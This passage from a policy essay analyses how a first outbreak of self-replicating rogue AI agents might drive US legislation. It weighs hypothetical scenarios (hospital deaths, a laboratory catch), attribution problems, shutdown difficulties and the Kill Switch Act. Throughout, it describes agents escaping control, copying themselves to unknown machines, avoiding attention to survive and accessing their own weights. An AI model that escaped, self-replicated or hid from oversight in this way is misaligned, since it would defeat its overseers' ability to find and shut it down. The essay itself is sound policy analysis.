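Blame would be harder to settle. The hospital group might have neglected its security, and the developer might say that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did. Lawyers would also dispute whether the outage killed anyone. In 2020 German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to bypass a Düsseldorf hospital after a ransomware attack. They dropped the case because they could not show that the delay had killed her. Many people would at first suspect an ordinary ransomware gang, so attribution to AI rates "partly".

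Deaths caused by agents that nobody commands would be unfamiliar, unlike ransomware attacks on hospitals. They would have all the features that Slovic associated with dread. Proposals would also be ready, because legislators have drafted bills on liability and shutdown powers. The outbreak would be only partly timely, since nobody would know how far the remaining copies had spread.

An outbreak that disables a hospital is less likely than the other two because an agent that depends on stolen or rented computers survives best by avoiding attention, and disabling a hospital would bring in the police and the intelligence services. It could still happen by accident, for example if agents overloaded a hospital's servers while using them for something else.

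Some people would turn against AI companies after the deaths, but others would want hospitals to buy AI systems that could find the intruders, so backlash also rates "partly". The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957, and the United States responded by spending more on science and space. A frightened government may likewise decide it needs more AI.

A first outbreak would more likely than not lead to a binding measure within a year. The measure would probably be narrow, such as security requirements for hospitals, compulsory reporting of agent attacks, or money for victims and repairs. The Department of Health and Human Services already regulates how hospitals protect patient data, so part of the response would not need a new law. Limits on AI development would be much harder to pass, particularly while the president can veto them. Deepwater Horizon is a reason to be cautious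 about these predictions, because it also combined deaths, shocking pictures and an obvious company to blame.

### Laboratory catch

The laboratory catch is the best of the three for learning about the risk, because it comes early and has a known cause and developer. It seems likely, since AI companies have already found many test escapes by checking their own records. Existing proposals for audits and incident reports would fit it well. But it has no victims and no visible damage.

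The company would announce the outbreak, explain it and report that it had caught the agents, all in one statement. It might well deserve credit for this, so a backlash is unlikely. The announcement would be sudden, but the company would have chosen its date. After the many test escapes of 2026, journalists could easily treat the outbreak as another, even though agents that had kept themselves running would be a real change.

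The public might never hear of a first outbreak. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argues that we were lucky to learn about the July attack, partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI then probably felt forced to disclose its role. If a lab caught an outbreak, there might be no victim willing to go public. The cloud company whose machines the agents used might know something was wrong but would have its own reputation to protect.

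If the company did publish an account, congressional hearings would be the most likely result. Three Mile Island led to more than hearings, but people had fled their homes and the regulator could already order changes. Thalidomide, also largely a near miss for the US, led to more as well, but Senator Kefauver's staff had a stalled bill to promote. A whistleblower who contradicted the company's account could make stronger action considerably more likely, since reformers would then have evidence of a cover-up.

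The outbreak from which governments would learn most about the technology could therefore affect policy the least. The hospital outbreak would affect it the most, although the harm might depend as much on one hospital group's old software as on the agents' abilities.

### No clear end date

Defenders could never be sure that they had found the last copy. Anthropic's researchers wrote that a self-replicating model would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off", Geo News reports. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found more than a hint of exaggeration in their paper. But a population of agents that spreads by copying itself has no central point, regardless of how well the experiment represented the real internet.

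This should help reformers on balance, since every new discovery would give them another chance. The Hugging Face attack had been over for more than six weeks when METR and Redwood published their review, yet Platformer wrote that its circumstances "roared back to life". An ongoing outbreak would produce new findings without anyone having to commission a review.

The developer would also lose the easiest way to end the discussion, which is to assure people that the model has been deactivated, because nobody could promise that about copies on unknown machines. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces notes on Sam Altman's visit to Congress after the July attack. Altman told reporters that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated, and when they asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he replied, "Not really."

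However, an unfinished crisis favours relief over prevention. The laws that Congress passed in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020 dealt with the pandemic's effects, and DeLeo and colleagues found none that aimed to prevent another one. Legislators might also tell reformers to wait for an inquiry, and investigators might refuse to report while the outbreak continued. People could get used to the agents, as they have got used to spam and computer viruses. Publishing an official monthly count of confirmed infections would make this less likely.

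### An origin nobody can prove

Investigators would have to establish whether AI was responsible and, if so, whose AI it was. People may answer the first question too quickly. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours in November 2026, and about 12,000 were cancelled. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, then repeated a contact's theory about superintelligence. In the same interview, he said his own cybersecurity agency considered the incidents unrelated and saw no sign of an attack, according to *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

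An official can therefore blame AI for a disruption without any evidence, and the public may believe it for a few days. That belief would satisfy the test of attribution, which concerns what people perceive. But a false claim would not help reform for long, because each correction gives sceptics a reason to doubt the next report.

The second question might never be answered, which would hinder any reform that depends on knowing who was responsible. Stone's theory of causal stories suggests that an event without a known human cause will look like an accident, and accidents lead to help for victims and more research. Courts could not award damages against an unknown defendant. Every AI company could also argue, with some justification, that it should not pay for a competitor's mistake.

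But legislators have dealt with unknown culprits before. The oil spill fund that Walter B. Jones promoted was meant partly for spills that nobody could trace to a ship. AI developers and cloud companies could jointly finance a similar fund, which would also give them a reason to watch one another. This proposal doesn't appear to be prominent in Congress, so it would be less ready than the bills on shutdown and liability.

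### A developer nobody can reach

Rules for American companies would be harder to pass if the agent's developer were unknown or abroad. The companies' lobbyists could argue that such rules would burden law-abiding firms and do nothing about the outbreak. A commentator quoted by Computer Weekly on the Kill Switch Act similarly says that criminals can run "open or foreign copies no US order can reach". He also considers detection the bottleneck, since nobody can shut down a system they have not detected.

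Other measures might nevertheless move faster if the developer were foreign. In November the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting restricted chips 18 days after the Nvidia scandal broke. If agents appeared to come from China, Congress could quickly back export controls, sanctions or military cyber operations. These would count as policy change, but they would treat the outbreak as an attack by a rival. People might then blame China and forget about the technology, and American developers could ask for help to stay ahead. Governments would also find it hard to reach an agreement, because two conditions that helped produce the treaties after Chernobyl, an undisputed origin and political alignment, would be missing.

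### Earlier incidents have used up some of the novelty

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote a week after the company's disclosure that insiders had long expected such an incident. Toner (2026) called this an open secret and said that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one. Even the July attack therefore surprised only outsiders. By December, a large part of the public had also heard of rogue agents.

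Amodei's forecast of a much larger outbreak could reduce public attention to a smaller, real one. IBTimes UK quotes his September essay as saying that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Compared with that, a real outbreak on a few thousand servers could seem like a relief, and people might conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

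The earlier incidents probably increase the effect an outbreak would have on officials. Kingdon found that an event has more effect when it confirms a concern people already half hold, and a member of Congress who signed a letter about "warning shots" in September would not need anyone to explain an outbreak in January. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the rogue AI activity of the preceding three months made it reasonable to consider autonomous spread. She added that such spread was possible but not guaranteed, and that its likelihood was unknown.

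The loss of novelty would reduce the chance of reform most after a quiet outbreak, because reform would then depend on people seeing the outbreak as a sign of something worse. It would matter much less if an outbreak caused deaths in a hospital, because those would make news anyway.

### Bills already drafted

The growing stock of drafted bills helps reformers more than anything else on this list because they no longer have to start from nothing. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a further bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. According to Lau and colleagues, a group of business leaders has published a plan that includes mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Crowell & Moring describe proposals with some bipartisan support that go as far as banning superintelligence.

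Congress might pass the most familiar bill even if it didn't fit the outbreak. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would let Homeland Security order a company to stop an AI system and fine the company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The House text would work differently in each of the hypothetical outbreaks.

In the quiet fraud, the agents pursue a goal that nobody intended, so the event might count as a loss of control. But the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, which probably excludes a small, freely available model. The company that made the model might also fall below the bill's revenue threshold. Even a company the bill covered could stop only the copies on its own computers.

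The hospital deaths fall short of the bill's threshold of ten, but the damage could easily exceed the alternative threshold of $100 million, and an unintended goal would be enough on its own. The bill would work well if the agents relied on a large company's model through its normal paid service, because the company could stop them by cutting off their accounts. If the agents carried their own copy of a model, an order to the company would not stop them. It would still require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which might help investigators find out where the outbreak began.

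For the laboratory catch, whether the event qualifies depends on what the agents were doing when they escaped. The bill excludes structured tests. An escape during ordinary work inside the company could qualify, since the bill lists a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of lost control. The company would then have to report the escape if it also offered the model to customers. But much of that report could stay secret, so the public might still depend on the company to announce what had happened.
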